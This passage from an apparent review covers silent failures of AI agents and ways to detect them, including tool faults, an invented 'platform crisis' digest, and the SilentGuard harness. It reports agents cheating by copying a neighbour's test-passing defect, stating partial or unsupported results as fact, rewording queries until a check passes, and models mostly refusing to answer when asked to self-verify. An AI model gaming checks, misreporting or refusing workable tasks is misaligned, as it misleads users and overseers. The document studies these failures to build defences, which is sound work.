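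In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that have read the same record do not fail independently, so agreement between them is weaker evidence, and one accepted cheat can become a common-cause failure. As with Gray Swan's measure, an agent can cheat in this way without stating anything false, because its code does pass the tests and the record correctly shows this. A teammate that builds on the code then passes on the defect in good faith.

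## How faults around an agent become plausible answers

A fault elsewhere in the system can also lead an agent to give a false answer, even if the agent doesn't skip a tool, hide a failure or cheat. A language model writes its reply from the text it receives, which includes its instructions, earlier messages and any data the harness supplies. If a fault leaves an error message or half a table in that text, the model can still write a fluent reply. Suppose the shop's stock database returns only the first of two pages of results, and the desk lamps are on the second. The agent queries the database, reads the result correctly and tells the manager that there are no desk lamps.

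### When partial data passes for complete data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured this by deliberately breaking tools. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and introduced nine types of fault. Every task had another route to the right answer. Across 2,100 runs, the agents reached the right answer in 45.6%, reported failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. The outcome depended heavily on the fault:

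| Fault | Right answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Failure reported or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial or misleading data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, but the agent correctly added the rows it received and was wrong only in saying that they were all the rows. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because this fault left the tool's output unchanged in 84 of 307 runs.

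The researchers then kept the tool and the timing of the fault the same and varied only what the tool returned. Runs ended in a wrong answer 35.2% of the time when it returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found a similar gap with six models. Agents treated a tool's reply as a problem in 91.3% of trials when it was an error message, but in 58.8% when it was a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so some of the 58.8% were probably not real detections.

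General instructions to be careful do little against this kind of fault. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool. Wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but they did not fall for partial data, because there the agent had obtained its value from a tool. Kraishan added a line asking agents to check each result, but it had no effect on whether they detected faults. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, had more success with a routine that made Claude Haiku 4.5 consider possible hazards in the data before it started. The share of relevant hazards that the model mentioned rose from about 74% to 90%.

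Many of these faults arise in the software between the agent and the data. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 scientific databases and tools. Of these, 52 arose in the interface that a database offers to other programs, and 25 in the code connecting that interface to the agent. Only a few came from misreading by the agent. The researchers looked for failures where the documentation suggested a problem, so the counts do not measure how often such failures occur in normal use.

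### The invented platform crisis

Wu studied a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac and sends its owner messages and daily digests. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the assistant failed while its automated indicators showed no problem. In one of them, the owner received a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and the crisis did not exist. The report grew out of a single bad character:

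1. A nightly job used a model to pick out notable points from about 290 saved notes. The text included a Unicode surrogate, a code that is valid only as half of a pair.
2. The program failed on this code while writing its request to the model, and sent an incomplete request.
3. The software that forwards requests rejected it with an error message, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The job wrote its diagnostic messages to the same output channel as its results. The script that collected the results therefore saved the error messages as if they were points from the notes.
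5. The job then asked a model to find connections between the points, and the model wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face.
6. The system sent this analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

The most important repair was adding ">&2" to the logging command. This sent diagnostic messages to a separate error channel, so they could no longer mix with the results.

The pipeline removed the clearest warning by presenting error messages as notes. But the text still contained the word "Error", and a more careful model might have reported that the notes were missing, so Wu seems too generous in arguing that the model behaved exactly as its training would suggest. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same weakness when Sethi and colleagues gave it failed lookups marked "ok".

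Three other incidents produced invented content. In one, the system saved a technical alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model gave instructions for granting a program full access to the disk. In another, a digest announced the public release of a software version that existed only in the project's change log. In the third, a model call failed, and a simple script filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it.

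Wu sorted all 22 incidents by cause:

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating environment | 1 | A text tool stopped at an invalid character and disabled a monitoring script for 7 days |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and worked without its filter for 5 days |
| Error lost or stripped of its cause | 5 | 67 automatic checks ran empty code, and so passed, for months |
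| Invented content | 4 | The platform crisis |
| Missing operational step or blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days |

The backups failed because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to the external disk. It also blocked the tools that the operators used to investigate. Those tools returned empty output, which the operators recorded as normal, so they could not tell whether there was nothing to find or access had been denied.

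Wu's range of 13 hours to 60 days omits a nine-hour outage in the same paper, in which three alarms failed. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved a note under a file name that the system reserved for control signals. This made the model answer every message with a standard token, which the system deleted before sending. The owner received no replies, although every component was working as designed.

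### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the cause of an incident into three parts. The *trigger* is the event that starts it, the *amplifier* is the design flaw that spreads it, and the *concealer* is the gap that keeps people from noticing it. In the platform crisis, the trigger was the bad character and the amplifier was the shared output channel. The main concealer was arguably the lack of a check comparing the finished report with the notes.

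Fixing only the trigger would not have prevented another invented report. The next request might fail because of a dropped connection, and its error message would end up among the notes in the same way. According to Wu, whenever a failure recurred, the first repair had fixed only the trigger. In one case, the operators added a missing line to one script, and two days later an automatic editing tool left the same line out of eight others.

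People found about 70% of the failures by noticing problems in the output, such as a digest that looked shallow or had not arrived. The system's 4,286 software tests found almost none, but Wu studied only failures that the tests had missed. The 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive owner, who set aside half an hour a week to read the output. A less attentive owner might still not have noticed some of these failures.

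For 15 of the incidents, Wu asked whether the system's automatic audit could have caught them beforehand. It would have fully caught none and given a partial warning of two. The checks the operators added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 (87%) from recurring.

Both results are close to what one would expect from the way Wu chose the incidents. Wu included an incident only if all automated indicators had stayed green, so a score near zero was almost guaranteed. And a check written in response to a fault should catch that fault the next time. A more informative finding is that 12 of the 15 incidents involved a kind of problem that no existing check covered, so using the same checks more carefully would not have helped with those.

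The study covers one system on one computer. Its owner and an AI assistant, Claude, classified the incidents without independent raters, so it is unclear whether other people would have assigned the same causes. Claude also drafted the paper under the owner's supervision. Wu does not claim that the frequencies apply to other systems. The step-by-step accounts are better evidence than the counts because they show how such failures can happen, even if other systems have them in different proportions.

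### Valid code that computes the wrong result

An agent can also lack information it needs even when every tool works. Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested this with CMBAgent, an open-source agent for astrophysics. It had to write code for 14 tasks using CAMB, a program that calculates properties of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The researchers compared the agent with and without access to CAMB's documentation, and also tested the language model GPT-4o-mini alone. They ran each task ten times in each set-up.

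A run scored zero if it produced no usable output file. Otherwise, its score was the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measured whether the code used the right inputs, and the other measured how closely the resulting curve matched a reference.

| Set-up | Runs with usable output | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 9% | About 0 |
| Agent without documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
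| Agent with documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

The model alone mostly failed visibly, because its code produced no usable file. The agent without documentation usually produced one, but in about 47% of its runs, or roughly three-quarters of those with usable output, the inputs were largely right and the results were wrong. This agent had up to 50 rounds to work on its code, which probably turned many visible failures into silent ones by helping it fix crashes without supplying the knowledge it lacked.

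Documentation did not prevent every silent failure. On one task the agent with documentation scored only 0.09, mainly because it usually left out a setting that controls the scale of the output, which made the results wrong by a factor of about 100,000. On another task it scored 0.02 because it averaged a whole curve into a single number. The documentation did not specify the units or the final processing steps for these quantities.

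Rawat and Flek also gave the agent four research problems, with five attempts at each. Two of them tested whether it would notice that the data could not settle the question:

- **Supernovae.** The agent had to estimate the share of dark energy in the universe and the rate at which the universe is expanding. Four attempts finished, and all got the dark energy share right. According to Rawat and Flek, the data could not determine the expansion rate without an independent measure of distance, so the agent's estimate only reflected the range it had assumed at the start. The agent reported it as a measurement.
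- **A galaxy's dark matter.** The agent's five estimates of the mass differed by a factor of almost 800, and none was close to the published value. Three attempts also gave implausible values for how concentrated the dark matter is. The agent never warned that its estimates were unreliable.

The agent should have warned the user that the expansion rate could not be determined from the data. Rawat and Flek criticise it for estimating the rate at all, but their prompt asked for an estimate.

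The other two problems tested longer analyses. In a study of how planets' sizes depend on their masses, the agent estimated one relation consistently but gave conflicting values for another and did not mention the conflict. In the last problem, on galaxies that bend light, four of five attempts failed to finish. The fifth gave a ratio of about 1.05, which differs from the published value of 1.019 by about four times the published uncertainty. The agent did not mention this difference either.

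GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so newer agents may well score higher. Five attempts per problem are also too few to estimate rates. But a stronger model would still need a way to determine which units the user expects, or to detect that the data are insufficient to answer the question.

### Code that passes its tests but remains insecure

Programmers can check the code an agent writes by running tests, but tests reveal only the problems they cover. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related Python tasks to seven coding-agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. In some tasks, the agents had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in others they had to repair a known vulnerability in real software.

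The systems completed 1,030 valid runs. Automatic security checks flagged 252 in which the code had passed the available functional tests. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures, including 39 where the agent had made a relevant but incomplete repair. The researchers sorted them into three types:

| Type | What the agent did | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Left out a protection that the task required | 82 (48.2%) |
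| Introduction | Added a new weakness | 52 (30.6%) |
| Inadequacy | Added a protection that an attacker could get around | 36 (21.2%) |

In one task, a program built a system command from a user's input, which would let an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed. Bai and colleagues rated 22 of the 170 failures as critical.

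Four of the systems divide the work among several agents, often including a reviewer. In the confirmed failures, the reviewers rarely flagged the weakness. In one example, the planning agent omitted a requirement that users open files only from a permitted folder. The programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewer checked that the code was functionally complete. Each later agent relied on the work it received, as the model did in Wu's platform crisis.

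Using a different system did not reliably avoid a weakness. On 26 tasks, at least three systems left or introduced the same type of weakness, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 failures. The systems shared both a model and the content of the tasks, so either could have been the common cause.

The 170 failures make up 16.5% of the runs, but this is not an estimate for coding agents in general, because the researchers chose later tasks partly to find more examples of rare failures and used only Python and one old model. Their automatic checks could also have missed weaknesses in other runs. The classification is somewhat better supported than Wu's, because a second researcher independently coded 35 cases and agreed substantially with the first.

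### How small error rates compound

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and each step may rely on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a task has *N* steps, all of which must be right, and each is right with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, so that an error in one doesn't affect the chance of an error in another, the probabilities multiply, as for the vials in a sterility test:

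chance that every step is right = *p*ᴺ

| Chance that one step is right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

At 99% per step, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half after 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

An agent is much more likely to succeed if it catches errors along the way. If it makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error. Over 100 steps, this raises its chance of success from 37% to 90%. But silent errors are the hardest to repair, because nothing prompts the agent to look for them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own mistakes.

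The independence assumption is often wrong, and real agents can do much better than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on single tasks and on chains of up to 20 tasks that require calls to web services. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of the single tasks. The formula predicts 0.949²⁰, or about 35%, for a chain of 20, but the model achieved 72.7%.

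Part of this gap comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate task. Successful runs also needed a median of only 14 calls, so a chain of 20 tasks did not always mean 20 separate steps. Wan and colleagues suggest that errors also cluster, because a model that copes with the early tasks tends to cope with the later ones. For example, if a model makes no errors in half of its runs and gets 90% of steps right in the other half, it gets 95% of steps right on average, and the formula predicts 36% success over 20 steps. Its actual success rate would be about 56%, because all the errors fall in half of the runs.

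Errors can also make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. The paper classified between 20% and 48% of agents' failures on three sets of tasks as resembling it, but cautions that deciding which steps were wrong is subjective.

It is unclear whether the risk of failure rises or falls as an agent works through a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a constant risk for each minute that a human would need for the task. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk probably declines instead. However, Zhao shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the usual graphs of success against task length cannot settle this. If some tasks are harder than others, the successes at great length are mostly on easy ones, so the risk appears to fall even if it is constant within every task.

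Zhao compared the same early steps in shorter and longer versions of a task. In four experiments with two models, accuracy on those steps was lower when the task had twice as many steps. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of data in the prompt. So *p* measured on short tasks can be too high for long ones, even before the first error.

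## Checking an agent's results

Agents rarely catch their own mistakes, so the harness or another program has to check their results. It can check the form of a request or reply, compare the agent's answer with the log of its tool calls, compare a claimed action with the real state of the system, or test whether several results are consistent.

### The form of a request or reply

Many online services publish a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the requests they accept. If the schema lists the allowed values of a field, a program can reject any other value before sending the request.

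*SilentProbe* describes a people-search service whose schema did not list the accepted values for job seniority. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people when it used the service's own code, "vp". With "vice_president", it found none and reported no error. Twelve models were also tested on another field, whose description gave only one of its eighteen accepted values as an example. All 88 requests used a value the service did not recognise. After the researchers added the accepted values to the schema, none of 89 requests failed in this way. But only 15.2% of the 721,320 fields they examined in public schemas had any rule that a machine could check.

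Checking a request's format doesn't catch a valid request for the wrong thing. One service described a car's condition as "used or new". When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" ones in all 23 attempts and received a plausible list of the wrong cars.

### The answer and the tool log

A program can search the harness's log to check whether the figures in an answer came from a tool. In the *SilentProbe* experiments, 94 runs ended with an empty result because the service had not understood the request. In 12% of these runs, the agent invented a figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers", which the check would catch because the figure appears nowhere in the log. In 41%, the agent told the user that there were no matches. The check would miss this error because the log also shows an empty result.

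The program also has to check that a figure came from the right tool call, not just that it appears somewhere in the log. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on shopping questions that required them to find the right tools among 1,665. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong value in 58.8% of its failures, and some of these values came from a tool that answered a different question.

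### The claimed action and the state of the system

If an agent claims to have changed something, a program can check the system itself for the change. For example, one task in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) is to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, and the program checks that this flight has a confirmed reservation in his name. The agent's confident wording cannot affect this check, though such wording seems to have influenced the model judges in Advani's study.

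This check catches a booking that never happened. As Gupta describes it, the check covers only the cheaper flight, so it would miss the error if an agent booked both. It also depends on someone specifying the right final state. A benchmark designer can do that in advance, but a company may have only the customer's request.

Many tasks also leave the system unchanged. If a manager asks how many lamps are in stock, there is no new record to inspect, and the service that gave the answer may be the only source of that number.

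### The count identity

Even without a second source, a program can send the same service several related requests and check whether the replies are consistent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a system called SilentGuard that uses this idea. An API is the interface that a service offers to other programs. A *silent API failure* is a reply that is marked successful but does not answer the request.

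Their main test applies to counts. Every record that matches condition A either matches condition B or doesn't, so:

count of (A and B) + count of (A and not B) = count of A

Suppose a catalogue contains 120 tumour samples. Of these, 45 have the quality label "pass", 10 have the label "pass-retest" and 65 have the label "fail". An agent asks how many tumour samples have the label "pass", and the harness sends the two other queries itself. The table shows what happens if the service works correctly and if it has one of four faults:

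| What the service does | Tumour and "pass" | Tumour and not "pass" | Sum | All tumour | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts correctly | 45 | 75 | 120 | 120 | Passes |
| Ignores the label | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | Fails |
| Adds one to every count | 46 | 76 | 122 | 121 | Fails |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Fails |
| Accepts any label that begins with "pass" | 55 | 65 | 120 | 120 | Passes |

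If the service ignores the label, the sum is 240 instead of 120. The count identity is an invariant, like the checksum for matrix multiplication, so it shows that there is an error but doesn't give the right count. In the last row, the service makes the same mistake in both queries, so the errors cancel and the test doesn't detect the fault.

For a question with several conditions, the harness tests each condition in turn, at a cost of two extra queries per condition. SilentGuard then proceeds as follows:

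1. If a result passes, the harness hands it to the model unchanged.
2. If it fails, the harness sends the same request again and releases the new result if that one passes.
3. If it fails again, the harness removes the number and tells the model that it could not verify it.
4. If the model still reports an unverified count, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

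SilentGuard also checks the form of a request by comparing the parameter names in it with the service's published list. It can also change the value of a filter and check whether the count changes. If the count for 2019 is the same as the count for 2020, the service has probably ignored the year.

### Silent failures in public research services

Dip and colleagues sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count without it. The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct count. Three APIs ignored a filter with a typo in its value. Of the 14 APIs they could test for page limits, six returned fewer records than requested without reporting it. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way.

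These counts show that many well-known services would not report such mistakes. Because the researchers chose the mistakes, the counts do not measure how often agents make them.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

To measure how agents respond, Dip and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentOrchBench. In each of its 36 tasks, the agent must find how many of 400 catalogue records match two or three conditions. The records are invented, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. The catalogue returns only a count, so the agent can't inspect the records. The researchers planted one of six faults in the service, which recurred on every call. They tested seven open-weight models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

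Without protection, the open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault, and SilentGuard cut this to 1.7%. It cut the rate for the GPT-5.6 models from 70.2% to 0.5%. SilentGuard did not reduce accuracy on fault-free tasks in either group. When unprotected, GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the three on fault-free tasks but gave the most wrong counts under faults (89.4%), because a model that reliably reports what its tools return will also reliably report the tools' errors.

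The researchers then separated three ingredients of SilentGuard. *Evidence* is a failed test which shows that the count cannot be right. *Permission* is an instruction that the agent may abstain by answering that the count cannot be determined. *Enforcement* means that the harness withholds the number instead of leaving the decision to the model. These are the results for the seven open models:

| Set-up | Evidence | Permission | Enforcement | Wrong answers under a fault | Right answers without a fault |
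|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | No | No | No | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Instruction to be cautious | No | Yes | No | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| Model judge blocks suspect results | No | When it blocks | Yes | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Warning about the failed test | Yes | No | No | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | Yes | Yes | No | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Model judge sees the test queries and blocks | Yes | When it blocks | Yes | 6.1% | 81.7% |
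| SilentGuard | Yes | When it withholds | Yes | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Neither permission nor blocking helped much without evidence, because a plausible wrong count looks the same as a right one. Evidence alone did not help much either, because agents that received a warning usually reported the number anyway. Their stated confidence did fall, from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. A person who read such an answer carefully would have had some reason to doubt it, so the 70.1% somewhat overstates the danger, though not for a program that reads only the number.

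Adding permission to the warning made the largest difference, which suggests that the agents had treated a number as the only acceptable kind of answer. The average was 18.2%, but the seven models ranged from 0% to 59%. With SilentGuard, no open model exceeded 3.7%. Among the GPT-5.6 models, Sol was wrong in only 2.3% of runs after a warning with permission, but Terra was wrong in 35.9% and Luna in 45.1%. Enforcement is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know in advance how a model will respond to a warning.

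When asked to run the test themselves, the GPT-5.6 models gave wrong counts in only 4.5% of runs with a fault, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%. Dip and colleagues think the models mostly refused to answer.

The harness's removal of the failed number also mattered. In a variant where the harness accepted only verified counts but left the failed one visible, the open models were wrong in 8.8% of runs and the GPT-5.6 models in 33.9%. About half of the open models' wrong answers came from agents that kept changing the query until one passed, then reported the count for that different question.

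### What SilentGuard costs and misses

SilentGuard needs no extra model calls, but it sent about five extra queries for each filtered count. A run with a fault took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2, and the agent processed nearly three times as much text. If the harness stopped at the first failed test, it would catch the same faults with 2.3 extra queries on faulty results, but correct results would still need the full set of queries.

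The larger drawback is that users often get no answer. When a fault was present, SilentGuard left 95.8% of questions unanswered, and the share of right answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some right answers were lost because one planted fault affected only queries containing "not", so it spoiled the harness's test but not the agent's count.

Dip and colleagues also estimated that if a quarter of tasks involve a fault, 100 tasks produce about 68 right and 22 wrong answers without protection, and about 64 right and 2 wrong answers with SilentGuard. Losing four right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones is worthwhile unless a right answer does more than five times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

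The researchers also tried to recover the right count by having the harness calculate it in another way. On the original faults, this *auto-repair* produced 57.3% right and 3.0% wrong answers, which looks much better than abstaining. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the harness on 216 tasks without a model:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84 | 132 | 0 |
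| SilentGuard | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Auto-repair | 79 | 102 | 35 |

Auto-repair marked 49 of its wrong answers as verified, so users would have had more reason to trust them than ordinary answers. SilentGuard's 53 wrong answers all came from faults that left the count identity true, such as a search that also accepted related forms of a word. Its error rate of 24.5% is a better guide to unfamiliar faults than the 1.7% rate on the original faults, because the test could detect most of those.

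The identity can also fail for harmless reasons. If 10 of the 120 tumour samples have no quality label, a database may count them neither as "pass" nor as "not pass", and the sum comes to 110. Live databases also change between queries. In the *SilentProbe* experiments, one total went from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 within two calls. The identity held in all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but 25 is a small sample.

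The test misses almost all false answers that are consistent with each other. It caught only 2.8% of the answers from a service built to adjust its other counts to fit the wrong one. Catching the rest would require an independent source.

### Weaker results on real services

Dip and colleagues also tested agents on nine real APIs, using documentation with one filter name deliberately changed. The open models gave wrong counts in 89.8% of runs without protection and in 21.3% with SilentGuard. Right answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%, so here the agents often recovered instead of abstaining.

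This improvement came from checking the filter names against the published list, which did just as well without the count identity, with 21.0% wrong. When this check rejects a request, it tells the agent which names are allowed, which probably explains the recoveries. A simple check of the request's form was enough because the fault was a wrong name.

Most of the remaining errors occurred on four services where users write filters inside a search phrase, as in many library catalogues. A list of parameter names can't reveal a mistake inside the phrase. The researchers later applied the count identity to 60 wrong answers from such services, and it would have caught only eight. In 38 cases the identity held because the agent had asked a different but consistent question, for example by using plain words instead of a search field.

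The name check also failed when the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings. The filter name was valid, but the service ignored the date, so every answer was wrong. SilentGuard detected that changing the date did not change the count, and cut wrong answers to 20.0%. But the agents gave the right count in only 2.9% of cases and no count in the remaining 77.1%.

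### Faults with and without an error message

Other benchmarks compare how agents cope with visible and silent faults. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, present ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks that require several simulated tools. A planted fault either returns an error message or returns wrong data in a valid format, and it either affects one call or persists. An agent recovers if it repeats the call, finds another route or stops when no route exists. The average recovery rates for nine models, after an instruction that tools might fail, were:

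| Fault | Affects one call | Persists |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong data in a valid format | 28% | 18% |

The lack of an error message mattered more when the fault was brief. Repeating the call fixes a brief fault, but an agent that sees no problem has no reason to repeat it. Persistent faults were hard to handle even with an error message, because the agent had to find another way to do the task or recognise that there was none.

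The instruction itself helped considerably on ToolMaze. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43.25% of the tasks that had a brief silent fault, up from 6.75% without it. A similar instruction had no effect on AgentOrchBench, probably because the wrong counts there look plausible, while wrong data in ToolMaze can look odd enough for a model to notice, such as a negative number of items in stock.

A harness can also send every call twice, even when nothing looks wrong. In Dip and colleagues' runs of ToolMaze, this raised success on brief silent faults from 39.9% to 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. The researchers had predicted otherwise, and they report that 13 of their 39 predictions failed. But sending calls twice barely helped with persistent faults, and it repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

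*PlanBench-XL* makes a more direct comparison by disabling the same tools each time and varying only what the replacements did. Some returned an error, some returned a wrong value, and others had a related but different function. Wrong values lowered accuracy the most for every model tested this way. Agents used the wrong value in a later call in 42.2% of cases, but they never used an error message as data. One planted value was a refund status of "tuna", which a check against a list of allowed values would have caught.

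In this benchmark's best-known result, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 11.4% when only the longest route to an answer remained. That drop mainly shows how badly agents cope with long routes, since accuracy was about 30% when a single route of any length remained.

Visible faults are not always easier for agents to handle than silent ones. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of fault in 1,106 tasks, leaving every task solvable. The best of the 12 models tested solved 51.3%. GPT-5.4 solved 72.7% of the tasks where a tool returned the right value in an unexpected format, but only 35.8% of those where a tool crashed or timed out. All 12 models did worst when part of the agent's request was lost or changed on its way to the tool, a fault similar to a silent API failure. Differences in the difficulty of the underlying tasks may explain some of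 these gaps.

In *ReliabilityBench*, agents failed most often under a visible fault, when services refused requests because too many had arrived. They completed 93.75% of tasks under that fault, 97.5% when tools returned partial data, and 98.75% when tools sometimes timed out. Each figure comes from only 80 runs, so the difference between refused requests and partial data is three runs. *ReliabilityBench* also used simple tasks and injected faults into only 15% to 20% of calls, so many runs may never have depended on a faulty reply. These results are weak evidence that silent faults are harmless.

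An error message helps only if the agent knows what to do next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested software that adds guidance to error messages. On brief errors in the ToolMaze benchmark, the software raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 3% to 43%, but it had no measurable benefit on a second benchmark.

### Warnings that offer another route

Guidance can help with silent faults too, if a program first detects them. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that learns rules from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive or that an order has one of a few known statuses. When a result breaks a rule, the software leaves the result visible and adds a warning that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could use. On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, this raised the success rate of four models from 10.9%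 to 28.1%.

When the researchers removed the list of tools from the warning, the agents did no better than without any warning, so the list was the part that helped. This helps explain why the same method left 72.2% of answers wrong on AgentOrchBench, where the learned rules flagged only 3.5% of the runs with a fault and asking the same service again returned the same wrong number. A warning can be enough when the agent has another source to check, but otherwise the harness has to make it abstain.

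Learned rules also raise false alarms, so SilentGuard only issues a warning when one of them fails. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, the warnings turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures.

Panthi and Abdelfattah then tested their rules on faults modelled on Wu's incidents and designed by someone who had not seen the rules. The software detected about 46% of these faults, compared with about 80% of the silent faults in ToolMaze. It caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. A corrupted value spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace it, and about two-thirds of those runs were still scored as successful.

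## How the detection methods compare

Learned rules, count identities and state checks all miss some of an agent's faults, and the checks on food, chips and robots also miss some. Most of these checks fall into six types, which differ mainly in what they compare the output with.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Typical delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Faults in a large share of the output | Rare faults, and clumped ones if the samples are neighbours | Days for a culture, years for a chip that rarely errs | Destroyed products or computing time |
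| Repetition | Brief faults, and faults whose results vary | Faults that recur in the same way | Microseconds to seconds | Up to twice the work |
| Invariants | Results that break a known relation | Errors that leave the relation true | Seconds or less | Finding a relation, plus extra calculations or queries |
| Independent reference | Errors in the property it measures, including steady ones | Errors that the reference shares, and errors in other properties | The time until the next comparison | A second source or instrument |
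| Anomaly monitoring | Sudden or unusual behaviour | Slow drift and plausible errors | Seconds to weeks | Investigating false alarms |
| Reports from users | Harm that people notice and can trace | Mild, common or delayed harm | Hours to years | The harm itself |

Most of the methods have a counterpart in each field:

| Method | Food and drugs | Chips | Robots and laboratories | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
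| Sampling | Sterility test on 20 vials | Checking 1% of a chip's running time | Blank wells on a plate | A person reads 200 failed runs |
| Repetition | Second test of the same lot | Each instruction run twice | One sample divided among 92 tubes | Each tool call sent twice |
| Invariants | – | Column sums of a matrix product | – | Counts that must add up |
| Independent reference | Test report compared with instrument files | Same calculation on a healthy chip | Surveyed floor marker | Booking looked up in the database |
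| Anomaly monitoring | Unexpected peak in a valsartan sample | Crashes that cluster on one core | Residual test on a position sensor | Word patterns typical of false success |
| Reports from users | Two babies with *Listeria* | Rows missing from a database | Chemists dispute A-Lab's compounds | Owner notices a shallow digest |

Invariants are fast to check and need no second source, but they are scarce outside computing. For example, a trace of toxin in milk powder breaks no simple relation that a factory could check. Even in computing, Dip and colleagues found an exact check for only 61 of 84 documented operations of public web services.

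Anomaly monitoring can take very little computing time. Advani's word-pattern detector runs in about a millisecond, roughly 3,300 times faster than a model judge, so a company could apply it to everything its agents do. The main expense is having someone investigate the alarms.

### What a repeat changes

Repeating an operation exposes a fault only if something that affects the result changes between attempts. If passing disturbances spoil one calculation in a million at random, the chance that both attempts are spoiled is one in a trillion, and the error goes undetected only if the two wrong answers match. ITHICA can also catch some permanent defects by repetition, because their effects vary with conditions inside the core.

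Repeating a call does little to reveal that a web service has ignored a misnamed filter, because the service runs the same code on the same request and returns the same wrong count. When Dip and colleagues sent every call twice under such faults, the open models still gave wrong answers in 74.4% of runs, compared with 74.0% without the repeat. On real services, the figures were 89.5% with the repeat and 89.8% without it.

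A shared contaminated ingredient defeats repetition too. In the case behind the cereulide recall, a second test for bacteria would again have found none.

Before repeating a process to check its result, it helps to know which part the repeat replaces. Running a program on a second core replaces the circuit but not the program. Querying a second web service replaces the code, but if both services copy their records from one database, a wrong record will appear in both replies.

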